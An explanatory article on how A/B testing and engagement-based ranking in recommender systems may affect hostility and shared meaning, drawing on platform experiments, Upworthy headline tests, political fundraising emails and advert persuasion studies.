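# How A/B testing and engagement metrics in recommender systems can harm culture

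## What A/B tests, engagement metrics and recommender systems are

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the videos on YouTube's home page or the products that Amazon suggests. Companies refine these systems largely through A/B tests, experiments in which they show each of two versions of something to a different, randomly chosen group of people. They then keep the version that scores better on a metric, a quantity they measure to judge success. On social media the metric is usually some form of engagement, meaning recorded user activity such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. News publishers and political campaigns also run A/B tests on headlines, fundraising emails and adverts.

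Critics argue that this practice harms culture. They say that years of keeping whatever draws the most reaction have filled feeds with hostile material, made people think worse of their political opponents, and left the public with less common ground. Their argument depends on several separate claims about software, readers and the people who post, and some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

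### How a recommender system chooses what to show

A large platform holds far more material than anyone could look at. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers, describes four stages by which software narrows it down. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation makes a quick, rough selection from the remaining items, which can number in the billions. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) puts the size of this selection at a few hundred to a few thousand items. Ranking scores each selected item for a particular user at a particular moment, usually by combining predictions of how likely that user is to click, like, reply or keep watching. Re-ranking adjusts the order to improve the list as a whole, for example so that one prolific poster does not fill the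 screen.

Engagement-based ranking orders items by how much engagement the software predicts they will draw. Few platforms rank by predicted engagement alone. As Stray and colleagues note, the ranking score may also include factors such as the credibility of a source, but predicted engagement is at the core of most systems.

Experiments usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without any prediction. Researchers use the chronological feed as a baseline for measuring amplification, which is how much more often a kind of content appears in a ranked feed than in the baseline feed. If 10 of every 100 posts in a user's chronological feed are angry, and 15 of every 100 in the ranked one are, the ranking has amplified angry posts by 50%. This figure depends on the baseline, and a chronological feed is not neutral, because an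 account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty chances to appear at the top. Moehring and colleagues warn that chronological feeds reward spam-like behaviour.

### Engagement as a proxy

A company may want advertising income, satisfied users who come back, or a healthier public life. These goals don't help software decide which post to show someone, because nobody can trace how that one choice affects whether the person is still a user next year, but clicks and viewing time give feedback on every item almost immediately. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives this as the reason almost every social media recommender primarily optimizes for predicted engagement.

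Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of what it wants. Stray and colleagues likewise define engagement as ordinary user behaviours that designers believe correlate with value to the user, the platform or somebody else.

Engagement is often an effective guide to what people want, according to *Bridging Systems* (2023), a paper on ranking and social division. But a person may also reply to a post out of anger, click on it only to find out what it is about, or watch a video out of temptation, as Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. A company can learn more from a survey answer than from a comment, because filling in a survey takes thought and the answer has a fairly plain meaning. A comment may express delight or disgust, and a simple count of comments treats the two alike. Researchers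 therefore distinguish engagement from stated preference, which is what users say they want when asked.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) compares a platform with a restaurant. People may eat more of a food that does them no good, and they may likewise consume more posts and videos that do them no good. A restaurant knows the nutritional content of its dishes, but a platform typically cannot observe how much its content benefits users, and new types of content appear every day.

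Advertising explains much of why companies settled on engagement. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took nearly 98 per cent of its revenue from adverts in the third quarter of 2026 ($63.06 billion of $64.60 billion), according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Advertisers pay to reach people, so a company can show more adverts when users spend longer in the feed, and it can use data on what they do there to target those adverts. Moehring and colleagues add that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and that investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences.

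Recommenders on the consumer platforms of the mid-2000s aimed mainly at relevance rather than engagement in its present form, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on platforms and user choice. YouTube later ranked videos by click-through rate, the share of people who click on a video when they see it, and in 2012 switched to expected watch time. YouTube may have had two reasons for this. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay attributes the switch to misleading thumbnails, which had become ubiquitous because they attracted clicks. *Agentic AI* gives a commercial reason, that longer sessions lead directly to more advertising.

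Advertising income does not determine every decision. Meta stated in a quarterly report to the US securities regulator that it sometimes updates its ranking to improve the user experience, and that these changes have reduced time spent. It listed this among the risks to its financial results, which suggests that the company can act against the metric and that doing so can lose it money. Subscription services without adverts need people to renew, and Stray and colleagues observe that current recommender designs struggle with such long-term outcomes.

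### How an A/B test decides between versions

In 2012 an employee working on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening the title line of adverts by joining it to the first line of text underneath. Nobody thought much of the idea, and more than six months passed before a developer coded it and showed the new layout to some users, picked at random, while others still saw the old one. Within hours an automatic alert flagged suspiciously high revenue, but there was no error. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments, that the change raised Bing's revenue by 12 per cent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience.

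In such tests, the old layout is called the control and the new one the treatment. Each user normally stays in the same group from one visit to the next. Because users are assigned to groups at random, the groups should be alike in every other respect, and a difference in behaviour that is too large to be luck must come from the change. The organisation judges which version is better by a measure agreed in advance, which Kohavi, Tang and Xu call the overall evaluation criterion. It must be measurable during the experiment, which often lasts a week or two, and the organisation must also believe that it drives long-term success. Bing's criterion weighed revenue against measures such as sessions per user, because revenue alone would have favoured filling the page with adverts.

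A/B tests also depend on users in one group not affecting users in the other. If one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, which is called interference, any comparison between individuals is biased. This matters a great deal for social media, because a feed in which people read and answer each other's posts may cause a lot of interference, whereas a new advert layout on a search engine causes little.

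Large internet companies run thousands to tens of thousands of these experiments a year. Recommendation algorithms are among the easiest things to test because changing them only requires changing software. In the typical sequence Stray and colleagues describe, a team alters the ranking, tries the new version on past data, and then gives it to a small group of users in an A/B test. If the results are good, the team gradually releases it to more people. The released version then becomes the control for the next experiment.

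The recommender ranks the posts, the metric scores the result, and the A/B test determines which version of the recommender stays in use. The recommender orders posts by the engagement it predicts from one user, and the company chooses between versions of the recommender by the engagement it has recorded from thousands of users or more. Choosing versions this way could make a feed angrier without any engineer wanting it to. If angrier feeds happened to score higher, the company would tend to keep the versions that produced them, and the team might never learn why those versions scored higher. Staff can overrule a result, and they negotiate when one metric rises and another falls, but they can only weigh effects that somebody has thought to measure.

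An organisation can A/B test a headline or a campaign email without a recommender system. It writes two versions, sends each to a random part of the audience, and uses the winning wording for everybody else.

### Disagreement and dislike

Polarisation can mean that people disagree more about issues such as taxation or immigration, or that they like each other less. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement as a basic feature of democracy that is not necessarily harmful. Its concern is affective polarisation, which combines loyalty to one's own side with hostility to the other. Either kind of polarisation can occur without the other, as when neighbours vote for different parties but get on well, or when people who barely differ on policy despise each other's party.

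Affective polarisation is the gap between warmth towards one's own political side and warmth towards the other. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer. The American National Election Studies, a US survey whose ratings go back to 1964, asks people to rate the Democratic and Republican parties from 0 to 100. Ratings above 50 mean the person feels favourable and warm, ratings below 50 mean the opposite, and 50 is for those who "don't feel particularly warm or cold". Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 points. Researchers average these gaps over many people.

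Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that the average rating of the opposite party in live interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024, while ratings of people's own party stayed fairly stable. The gap therefore widened by roughly half a point a year, which helps in judging the size of any effect found in an experiment on feeds. The trend alone does not show what caused it.

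The feeling thermometer is a crude measure, but the American evidence on affective polarization comes primarily from one series of them, as Tyler and Iyengar (2023) note in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*. A low rating does not show hatred, since the question asks only about favourable and warm feelings. Respondents may also be thinking more of party leaders and activists than of their neighbours. Good Authority reports that people who fill in the survey by themselves rate the other party about 6 to 8 points lower than people who talk to an interviewer. The thermometer is therefore more reliable for comparing groups who answered the same question in the same way than for measuring how hostile a country is.

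### The alleged harms and the chain that leads to them

Critics of what engagement does to culture often conflate three harms. The first is more hostile content, meaning that insults, outrage and attacks on the other side make up a larger share of what people see. The second is more hostile people, who feel colder towards their opponents even after they close the app. The third is a loss of coherent shared meaning, by which critics mean that people no longer have enough facts, references and uses of words in common to understand one another, or even to disagree about the same thing.

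Hostile posts, ill feeling toward other people and loss of shared meaning call for different evidence. Researchers can count hostile posts and can ask people to rate their feelings on a survey "thermometer", but no comparable instrument exists for shared meaning. Each can also occur without the others. A reader may scroll past many insults and feel no different about anybody, while a feed of cheerful nonsense might erode shared meaning without containing any hostility. Loss of shared meaning would also be a collective harm of the type that Moehring and colleagues call systemic, meaning that it is widespread, arises from feedback between the recommender and many other parties, and is difficult to reverse just by improving the software.

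The argument that A/B testing and engagement metrics cause these harms has six links.

1. **Testing.** A/B tests keep the versions that raise engagement, and the metric leaves out something that people value.
2. **Ranking.** The recommender orders each user's feed largely by predicted engagement.
3. **Amplification.** This ordering shows people more hostile or sensational material than a chronological feed would.
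4. **Attitudes.** Seeing that material makes readers more hostile towards the other side.
5. **Adaptation.** People who post notice what gets a response and produce more of it, so that the supply of content changes for everyone.
6. **Shared meaning.** Over time the changes in content and in people leave a public that understands itself less well.

Each link can hold or fail separately. A ranking may amplify angry posts without changing readers' attitudes, because those attitudes come mostly from family, work or television. A politician who finds that insults reach more people has a reason to adapt by writing more of them, even if no reader's opinion changes. Good evidence for the early links is not evidence for the later ones, although people often treat it as such in public debate.

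A stronger claim about readers is that recommender systems cause preference shift, meaning that they change what users want. A user who always liked angry posts and one who learned to like them from the feed may have identical click records. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects to the usual choice between blaming the algorithm for negativity on Twitter and blaming the users, because such patterns emerge from both together. This makes responsibility hard to apportion, but the optimization target still matters because people respond to whatever a platform rewards.

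Platforms could reward something other than engagement. Bridging-based ranking, for example, favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Such alternatives are possible remedies, and they also help test whether rewarding engagement changes content and attitudes. If a feed with a different target left both unchanged, that would count against engagement as the cause.

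## How an A/B test chooses a winner, and what its metric leaves out

Suppose a video site wants to know whether larger preview images make people more likely to click. It randomly assigns 40,000 people to see the old images and another 40,000 to see larger ones. Of the people shown the old images, 400 (1.0%) click, and of those shown the larger ones, 480 (1.2%) do. Two random groups would differ a little even if everyone saw the same images, so the site has to work out whether chance could explain a gap of 0.2 percentage points.

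### From a random split to a decision

The standard error measures how much the difference between two groups typically varies by luck. If p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates and n is the number of people in each group, then

standard error = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

With these numbers, the standard error is √( [0.0099 + 0.0119] / 40,000 ), which is about 0.00074, or 0.074 percentage points. The z-score is the difference divided by the standard error, 0.2 / 0.074, or about 2.7.

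The company then applies a decision rule. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), gives 95% confidence as the common standard, which requires a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the two kinds of image were equally good, a z-score at least as far from zero as 2.7 would occur in only about one test in 150. The larger images pass, so the company releases them to everyone. The size of the improvement is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.34 percentage points.

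The result also depends on how many people are in the test. With 10,000 in each group and the same click rates, the z-score would be about 1.4 and the site would have no clear winner. A rise from 1.00% to 1.01% would need about 7.6 million people in each group to pass. A platform with billions of users can therefore find and keep improvements that are too small for a small website to detect.

The rule also accepts some changes that have no effect. Kohavi and colleagues recommend running A/A tests, in which both groups see the same version, and about 5% of these should show a significant difference. Out of 10,000 tests of changes that do nothing, about 500 would pass the threshold, half of them as apparent improvements. Teams that check the results every day and stop at the first significant one will get more false positives than this.

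A/B tests last from three days to three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Social media platforms may need less than a week to see users' behaviour change, while travel booking sites often have to wait much longer.

### Bandits and the build-up of small wins

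In an evenly split A/B test, half of the people see the worse version until the test ends. A bandit algorithm reduces that share by shifting traffic towards the leading version during the test. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to divide their coins between finding out which one pays best and playing the one that looks best so far.

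In one common method, Thompson sampling, the software keeps a range of plausible click rates for each version. When a visitor arrives, it draws one rate at random from each range, shows the version with the higher rate, and updates that version's range according to whether the visitor clicks. If 4,000 people had seen each set of preview images, with 40 clicks for the old images and 48 for the larger ones, the larger images would get the higher draw about 80% of the time, so about 80% of new visitors would see them. If 40,000 people had seen each set and clicked at the same rates, more than 99% of new visitors would see the larger images.

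Bandits work best when results arrive quickly, which favours clicks over anything that takes weeks to appear. They can also keep changing a product that nobody is actively developing. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a contextual bandit, which learns from the data it collects to choose different versions for different users.

Meta alone runs hundreds of thousands of tests a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Most tested ideas fail. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, and that about 10% of Google's roughly 12,000 experiments in 2009 led to business changes.

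The remaining wins add up. If a company shipped 200 changes that each raised viewing time by 0.1%, and the gains compounded, viewing time would rise by about 22%. Losses that the company doesn't measure can compound in the same way. If each change also reduced users' trust in what they saw by 0.1%, trust would fall by about 18%, although each loss would be too small for most tests to detect.

Each test starts from the winner of an earlier one, so the product keeps changing in whichever direction raises the metric, and it can end up somewhere nobody planned. Similarly, a grower who saves seed only from the heaviest tomatoes may end up with bland ones after some years without ever having wanted them. A company can check the accumulated effect by keeping a small group of users, called a holdout, on an old version for months or years. Sigerson and colleagues say that holdouts take a lot of engineering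 work and that companies typically reserve them for their most important changes.

### The Bing bug and the overall evaluation criterion

A bug in an experiment on Bing once gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user went up by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the broken version was a large improvement by the obvious measures.

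Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and that they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked more relevant next to bad results. The researchers compare this with a shop that raises its prices, makes more money for a while and then loses its customers.

Their remedy was a better overall evaluation criterion. They began by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

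queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters fix the number of users in each group, so a test can't improve that number. Queries per session are hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which Bing's criterion balances against revenue. Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing it because satisfied users come back more often.

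In a hypothetical example, 100 people each have 10 search sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 2,000 queries. If bad results push them to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 2,200. If they later cut back to nine sessions a month, it falls to 1,980, below the original total. A short test judged by the number of queries would record the rise but might end before the fall.

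Bing later made its search results worse on purpose to see how users would respond. Sigerson and colleagues report that users put more effort into rewording their searches, gradually lost confidence, and came back less often. The experiment supports using sessions per user as a metric for a search engine, where people usually arrive with a task and leave when it is done.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments

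People open a social media feed for many reasons, including boredom or to return to an argument, so frequent visits are weak evidence that they are satisfied. Facebook ran into this problem in 2020 when it tried to reduce harmful material. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, describes a series of experiments that staff called "P(Bad for the World)", meaning the probability that a post is bad for the world.

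Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that had reached many people. The team then trained a machine-learning model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world, and ranked those posts lower in the feed. In early tests, people saw less objectionable material. But they also opened Facebook less often, and executives closely watched that metric, which the company called "sessions".

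In a summary that the Times reviewed, the team called the results good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, and neither sessions nor time spent went down. Facebook approved this weaker version.

A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the Times had no authority over such decisions. Still, the team's own summary is good evidence that a fall in visits led it to weaken a change that otherwise worked. Visits may have fallen because people missed the provocation, or because the stronger version removed posts they had good reasons to want. The model's predictions came from a survey with a very broad question,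 and users could disagree about what is bad for the world.

A company can write such a trade-off into its overall evaluation criterion, which may be a weighted sum of several metrics. Suppose a change reduces sessions by 0.2% and the number of "bad for the world" posts people see by 5%. If these are the only effects that count, the company should ship the change only if it is willing to lose at least 0.04% of its sessions for each 1% cut in such posts. The company has to choose that rate itself, because no statistical method can determine it. If it leaves the posts out of the sum, it treats a reduction in them as having no value.

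### When longer tests give a different answer

Facebook once tested sending people far fewer notifications, keeping only the most relevant ones. Usage fell at first, but the data scientists suspected that happier users would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Usage gradually recovered and then passed the comparison group's, according to their post, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). If Facebook had judged the change after two weeks, it would have rejected it and kept sending the extra notifications, which annoyed users and lowered usage in the long run.

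Similar reversals have happened with the quality of what people see. All three of these come from Sigerson and colleagues:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was above the comparison group |
| Facebook removed some quality safeguards from the ranking for a random group | After one month, activity was higher by most measures | After two years, overall activity was lower |
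| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was above the comparison group |

In Facebook's test, the safeguards against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to carry adverts mattered most. These cases suggest that low-quality content can raise usage for a few weeks but lower it over a year or two, which would give a company that plans that far ahead a commercial reason to remove it. The "bad for the world" experiments involved the same kind of change, so a longer test of the stronger version might have shown visits recovering. The Times article doesn't report how long either test ran.

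Reversals appear to be uncommon. Netflix reviewed 200 past tests and found that in 95% of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft said in 2012 that it could find no experiment in which a significant result in one direction had later become significant in the other. The experts at the workshop agreed that reversals are rare and that published accounts exaggerate them because they make interesting stories. But they said reversals are more likely in some cases, including changes to content quality, and feeds depend heavily on such changes. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Few companies run long tests, and teams usually stop experiments with very large effects early.

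Even when an effect doesn't change direction, a short test may capture only a small part of it. On social media, a ranking change takes around a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week test would capture about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. A slow loss of users could easily be too small to be statistically significant by then.

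Companies try to get around this by finding short-term measures that predict long-term ones, but a measure that predicted well in past tests can stop doing so once people try to raise it. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a team that notices engagement after seven days predicts engagement after 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. The seven-day figure rises but no longer predicts 60-day engagement as it did before.

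Running a test for longer also doesn't change what the company measures. A two-year test that counted daily users could show that people were leaving, but not that those who stayed had grown more hostile, unless somebody asked them. It could also miss the effects that the two groups had on each other.

### Who decides what to launch

Defenders of testing point out that without it, companies would still change their products but would know less about the results. Bing (2013) reported that experiments quite often raise or lower revenue by 1% unintentionally, and gave this as the reason to test everything. Testing can also reveal changes that hurt users. Without a randomly chosen comparison group, Facebook's data scientists would have had little chance of learning that their notifications were driving people away.

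People also choose the metric. A company could use the same statistics to pick the feed with the fewest posts that users call bad for the world. The workshop experts described test results as one of several inputs to a launch decision, alongside drawbacks and benefits that the metrics don't capture. This is a good defence of testing as a method, but a weaker defence of a company that runs tens of thousands of tests a year. Its managers can't discuss each small change at length, so they will settle many of the decisions using a metric they chose once.

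Managers at Facebook and Instagram partly overrode the metrics after testing whether to hide the number of likes on posts. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper published by the Shorenstein Center, reports that hiding likes reduced measures of revenue, advertising and engagement on both platforms, but also made likes less important to teenagers and had positive effects on their well-being. The company dropped the idea on Facebook, where teenagers were a much smaller share of users. It launched the feature on Instagram in May 2021, partly because policymakers, journalists and academics liked it, but left it off by default, so users had to find it and turn it on.

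The choice of default came up again in August 2026, when four US states took Meta to trial in Oakland over harm to young people. Internal documents showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", an Instagram feature that encourages people to pause (Stanciuc, *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less than hoped*, 2026). Meta had told the public that more than 90% of those who turned it on kept it on. Both figures can be correct, since the first covers all teenagers and the second only those who had turned the feature on. According to Europa Press (*Meta evitó activar por defecto una protección para adolescentes en Instagram*, 2026), Meta had declined to turn it on by default for teenagers so as not to harm "key metrics", and made it the default only in late 2024. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its safety record in court and objected to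 the emphasis on low usage (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*, 2026).

*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a pretrial ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes an employee who worried that the goal of driving sessions "incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". It also cites a 2023 Instagram presentation, which found that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times more likely to delete the app. This is only a correlation, but it fits the pattern in the longer tests, where a change that raises usage now may lose the company users later.

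These documents concern teenagers' well-being rather than hostility or politics, and lawyers selected the quotations. Meta had complained of "cherry-picked quotes" in a related filing (The National, 2025). The messages therefore show that some staff saw a conflict between the metric and the users, but not how often that conflict decided a launch. A jury might have heard much more about this from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but the trial ended before he could testify. Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*).

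## Testing headlines, fundraising emails and political adverts

A change to a feed's ranking moves thousands of posts at once, so it can be hard to tell what kind of content the winning version promotes. Tests of single messages are easier to interpret. When a publisher tests two headlines for the same story, only the wording differs, so the result shows which wording scores higher on the metric.

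### Upworthy's method

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 to win large audiences for "stuff that matters", ran a test for every article it published. In one early success, a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" drew 17 million views after the caption became "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", according to *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025).

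*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that editors at Upworthy commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and tested the four or five most promising. According to *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021), the website showed each visitor one version at random, alongside or below another article, and recorded whether they clicked. Editors watched the results on a dashboard and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They usually published the version that had done best, though they could choose a different one or write new headlines and test again.

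Upworthy's tests were statistically weak. Nobody calculated in advance how many visitors a test needed, and the dashboard's "significance" figure was a score that the company had devised itself and kept changing. The average version had 3,569 views and 54 clicks, according to *LOLA* (2024), a paper on automating such experiments. At that size, two click rates near the average of 1.5% have to differ by almost 0.6 percentage points to pass the usual 95% threshold. Few rewrites make that much difference, so many of the winners must have won by luck.

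Researchers can get around this by pooling the tests. Matias and colleagues published all 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015, which received 538 million views in total. They later found that 22% of the tests had probably not assigned visitors properly. During the second half of 2013, a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic, seems to have shown everyone the same version for a while before switching to the next. Matias (2024) reports that seven research teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests and none of their findings changed materially.

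### Which headlines win

Robertson and colleagues used 22,743 of these tests to find out whether negative words attract clicks. After they removed tests that didn't compare different headlines, 12,448 remained, with about 54,000 headlines. They counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story, so the subject matter couldn't explain the result. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. This happened even though Upworthy marketed itself as a positive news outlet.

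These are relative changes, and they are small. A 2.3% increase raises the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 views. Detecting it in a single test would take about a million views per headline. If two headlines differed only by one negative word, the more negative one would win a typical Upworthy test about 55% of the time. Over thousands of tests, this slight advantage could make a site's headlines gloomier, especially if writers learned from the winners. But the headlines that Upworthy's staff wrote for testing contained slightly more positive words than negative ones.

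Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, while moral language and words associated with joy or fear lowered it. Words associated with anger had no clear effect, contrary to the common idea that anger gets clicks. However, an exploratory analysis linked blends of emotions such as outrage and disapproval to more clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private. If so, a headline test and a feed that rewards shares would favour different emotions, even though both measure engagement.

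Later work gives the finding mixed support. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original numbers exactly, then used two language models to assess the meaning of each headline instead of counting words. Negative headlines still did better, but positive ones no longer did worse. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analysed 43,932 headlines and found that the effect of mentioning group identities adds to the effect of negative wording. This is closer to what critics fear, because a headline about a rival group's wrongdoing combines the two.

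The broadest test, a preprint titled *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, draws on more than 150,000 headline experiments. It found that negative headlines did no better on average across 398 news platforms around the world, though their effect varied widely and depended on what readers wanted from the news. Upworthy's result may therefore be sound for its own readers in 2013–2015 without applying to news in general.

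Other features also attract clicks, and some seem harmless. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, examined 7,371 headline tests at *The Washington Post* and more than 22,000 from Upworthy. The *Post* used Thompson sampling, the bandit method described earlier, and if no clear winner emerged within 20 minutes, it kept the headline with the highest click rate. On both sites, headlines with more common words and easier sentences got more clicks. The effect was again tiny, as differences in simplicity accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in click rates between rival headlines at the *Post* and even less at Upworthy. But on a site with 70 million monthly visitors, raising the click rate by 0.1 percentage points would mean more than 200,000 additional readers.

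Aubin Le Quéré and Matias studied how much headlines give away by scoring their concreteness in 8,977 tests, on a scale where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62. More concrete headlines won when all the headlines in a test were very vague, but vaguer ones won when all were very concrete. Being more specific helped in the range that covered about 9% of the tests, and hurt in the range that covered about half. Upworthy's writers could therefore often gain clicks by leaving something out, but they lost clicks if they left out too much.

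*Linguistic effects on news headline success* compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found that the pronouns "I", "she" and "they" raised click rates while "we" lowered them, according to Matias's summary.

None of these features predicts winners well. Upworthy tested four headlines, all promising something upsetting, for a story about a little girl's reaction to some cartoons. The one ending "It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%, compared with 0.66% for one that called her answer "Incredibly Troubling". Some of that gap may be luck, but it is far larger than the average effect of a negative word.

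Upworthy's style also seems to have become less effective. Robertson and colleagues found that its later headlines drew fewer clicks than its early ones, perhaps because readers had got used to the style. Other publishers had copied it by then. In March 2015 the co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and in 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to show fewer headlines of this kind.

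### Political emails

Campaigns test emails in much the same way, but count how many people open them or donate. Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and political organisations during the 2020 US election cycle. They looked for six deceptive or clickbait tactics that senders use to get an email opened, and concluded that such tactics were "the norm, not the exception".

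The researchers classify three of the six as dark patterns, meaning that they actively deceive the recipient. MediaPost's *Political Email Campaigns Use 'Devious' Fundraising Tactics, Princeton Study Finds* quotes their example of a "From:" line that makes an email look like part of an ongoing conversation. Sensational subject lines are a milder form of manipulation.

Most of the roughly 100,000 emails in an earlier version of the study used at least one of the six tactics, according to *New research project reveals manipulative practices in political emails*, a notice from the German research institute GESIS. Blue State, a fundraising agency that criticises these methods, says the vast majority of campaigns used them at least occasionally. These totals count a lurid subject line the same as a faked reply, so they don't show that most political emails were fraudulent.

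Counting how often campaigns use these tactics also doesn't show that testing produced them, since campaigns copy one another and some consultants would use false deadlines without any test. But a test based on how many people open an email is unlikely to reject a fake "Re:", because recipients can only discover the trick after opening it. They may then ignore later emails, including those from other campaigns. Each campaign measures only its own results, usually soon after sending, so it has little reason to notice that it is reducing the trust all campaigns rely on.

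Fundraisers appear to have noticed the combined effect. In July 2026, two leading fundraisers told the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections that one of their biggest challenges was reaching donors who were sceptical about where their money went (*Election Briefing*, 2026). They recommended sending better emails rather than more. Their complaint is consistent with a loss of trust, but donors could have become sceptical for other reasons.

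### Adverts tested for persuasion

A campaign can instead test whether a message changes how people intend to vote. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments from the 2018 and 2020 US elections. They covered 617 video adverts, all for Democrats or against Republicans, and more than 500,000 respondents. Swayable, a company that tests adverts for campaigns, ran the experiments as online surveys. Some respondents watched an advert and others watched an unrelated public-service video, such as one about texting while driving. Swayable then asked both groups how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

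The study includes every Swayable experiment that met its criteria, so campaigns couldn't hide their failures. Four of its eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the academics did the analysis independently and had permission to publish whatever they found.

The average advert moved voting intention by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020, the average effect was 1.2 points in races below the presidential level and 0.8 points in the presidential race. An advert's true effect was typically about 50% above or below the average. If a campaign made five adverts that varied this much and could identify the best one, that advert would be about 60% more persuasive than average.

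No type of message reliably worked best. Research assistants coded the adverts for about 30 features, including negative tone, anger, enthusiasm, facts about policy and who delivered the message. Hewitt and colleagues then checked 39 times whether a feature had the same effect from one kind of election to another, and found only one consistent result. Pushier adverts made people view the candidate more favourably in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't reliably change voting intention. Some features that predicted success in 2018 didn't predict it in 2020. The researchers conclude that campaigns may have no substitute for testing each advert.

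To estimate what testing is worth, they simulated a US Senate campaign in which untested advertising costs $200 per vote gained, an advert costs $15,000 to make, and each survey respondent costs $2.50. The best strategy was to spend roughly 10–13% of the media budget on testing:

| Media budget | Votes gained without testing | Extra votes from testing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | about 1,600 | 32% |
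| $5 million | 25,000 | about 15,200 | 61% |

Richer campaigns benefit more from testing because they can afford larger tests and can show the winning advert to more people. Hewitt and colleagues therefore warn that testing increases the influence of money in elections.

These gains depend on an assumption that nobody has properly tested. Adverts have much smaller effects in real life than in a survey taken immediately afterwards, and the simulation assumes that every advert's effect shrinks by the same proportion. If some effects fade faster than others, a campaign may pick the wrong advert.

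### Clicks, donations and persuasion

Suppose a campaign sends two emails, each to 10,000 supporters. The first uses a false deadline, brings in 60 donations and annoys 1,000 people. The second brings in 50 donations and annoys nobody. The first wins a test that counts donations, because annoyed and indifferent readers both count as zero. A persuasion test surveys a sample of everyone who saw the message, so people put off by the message lower the average.

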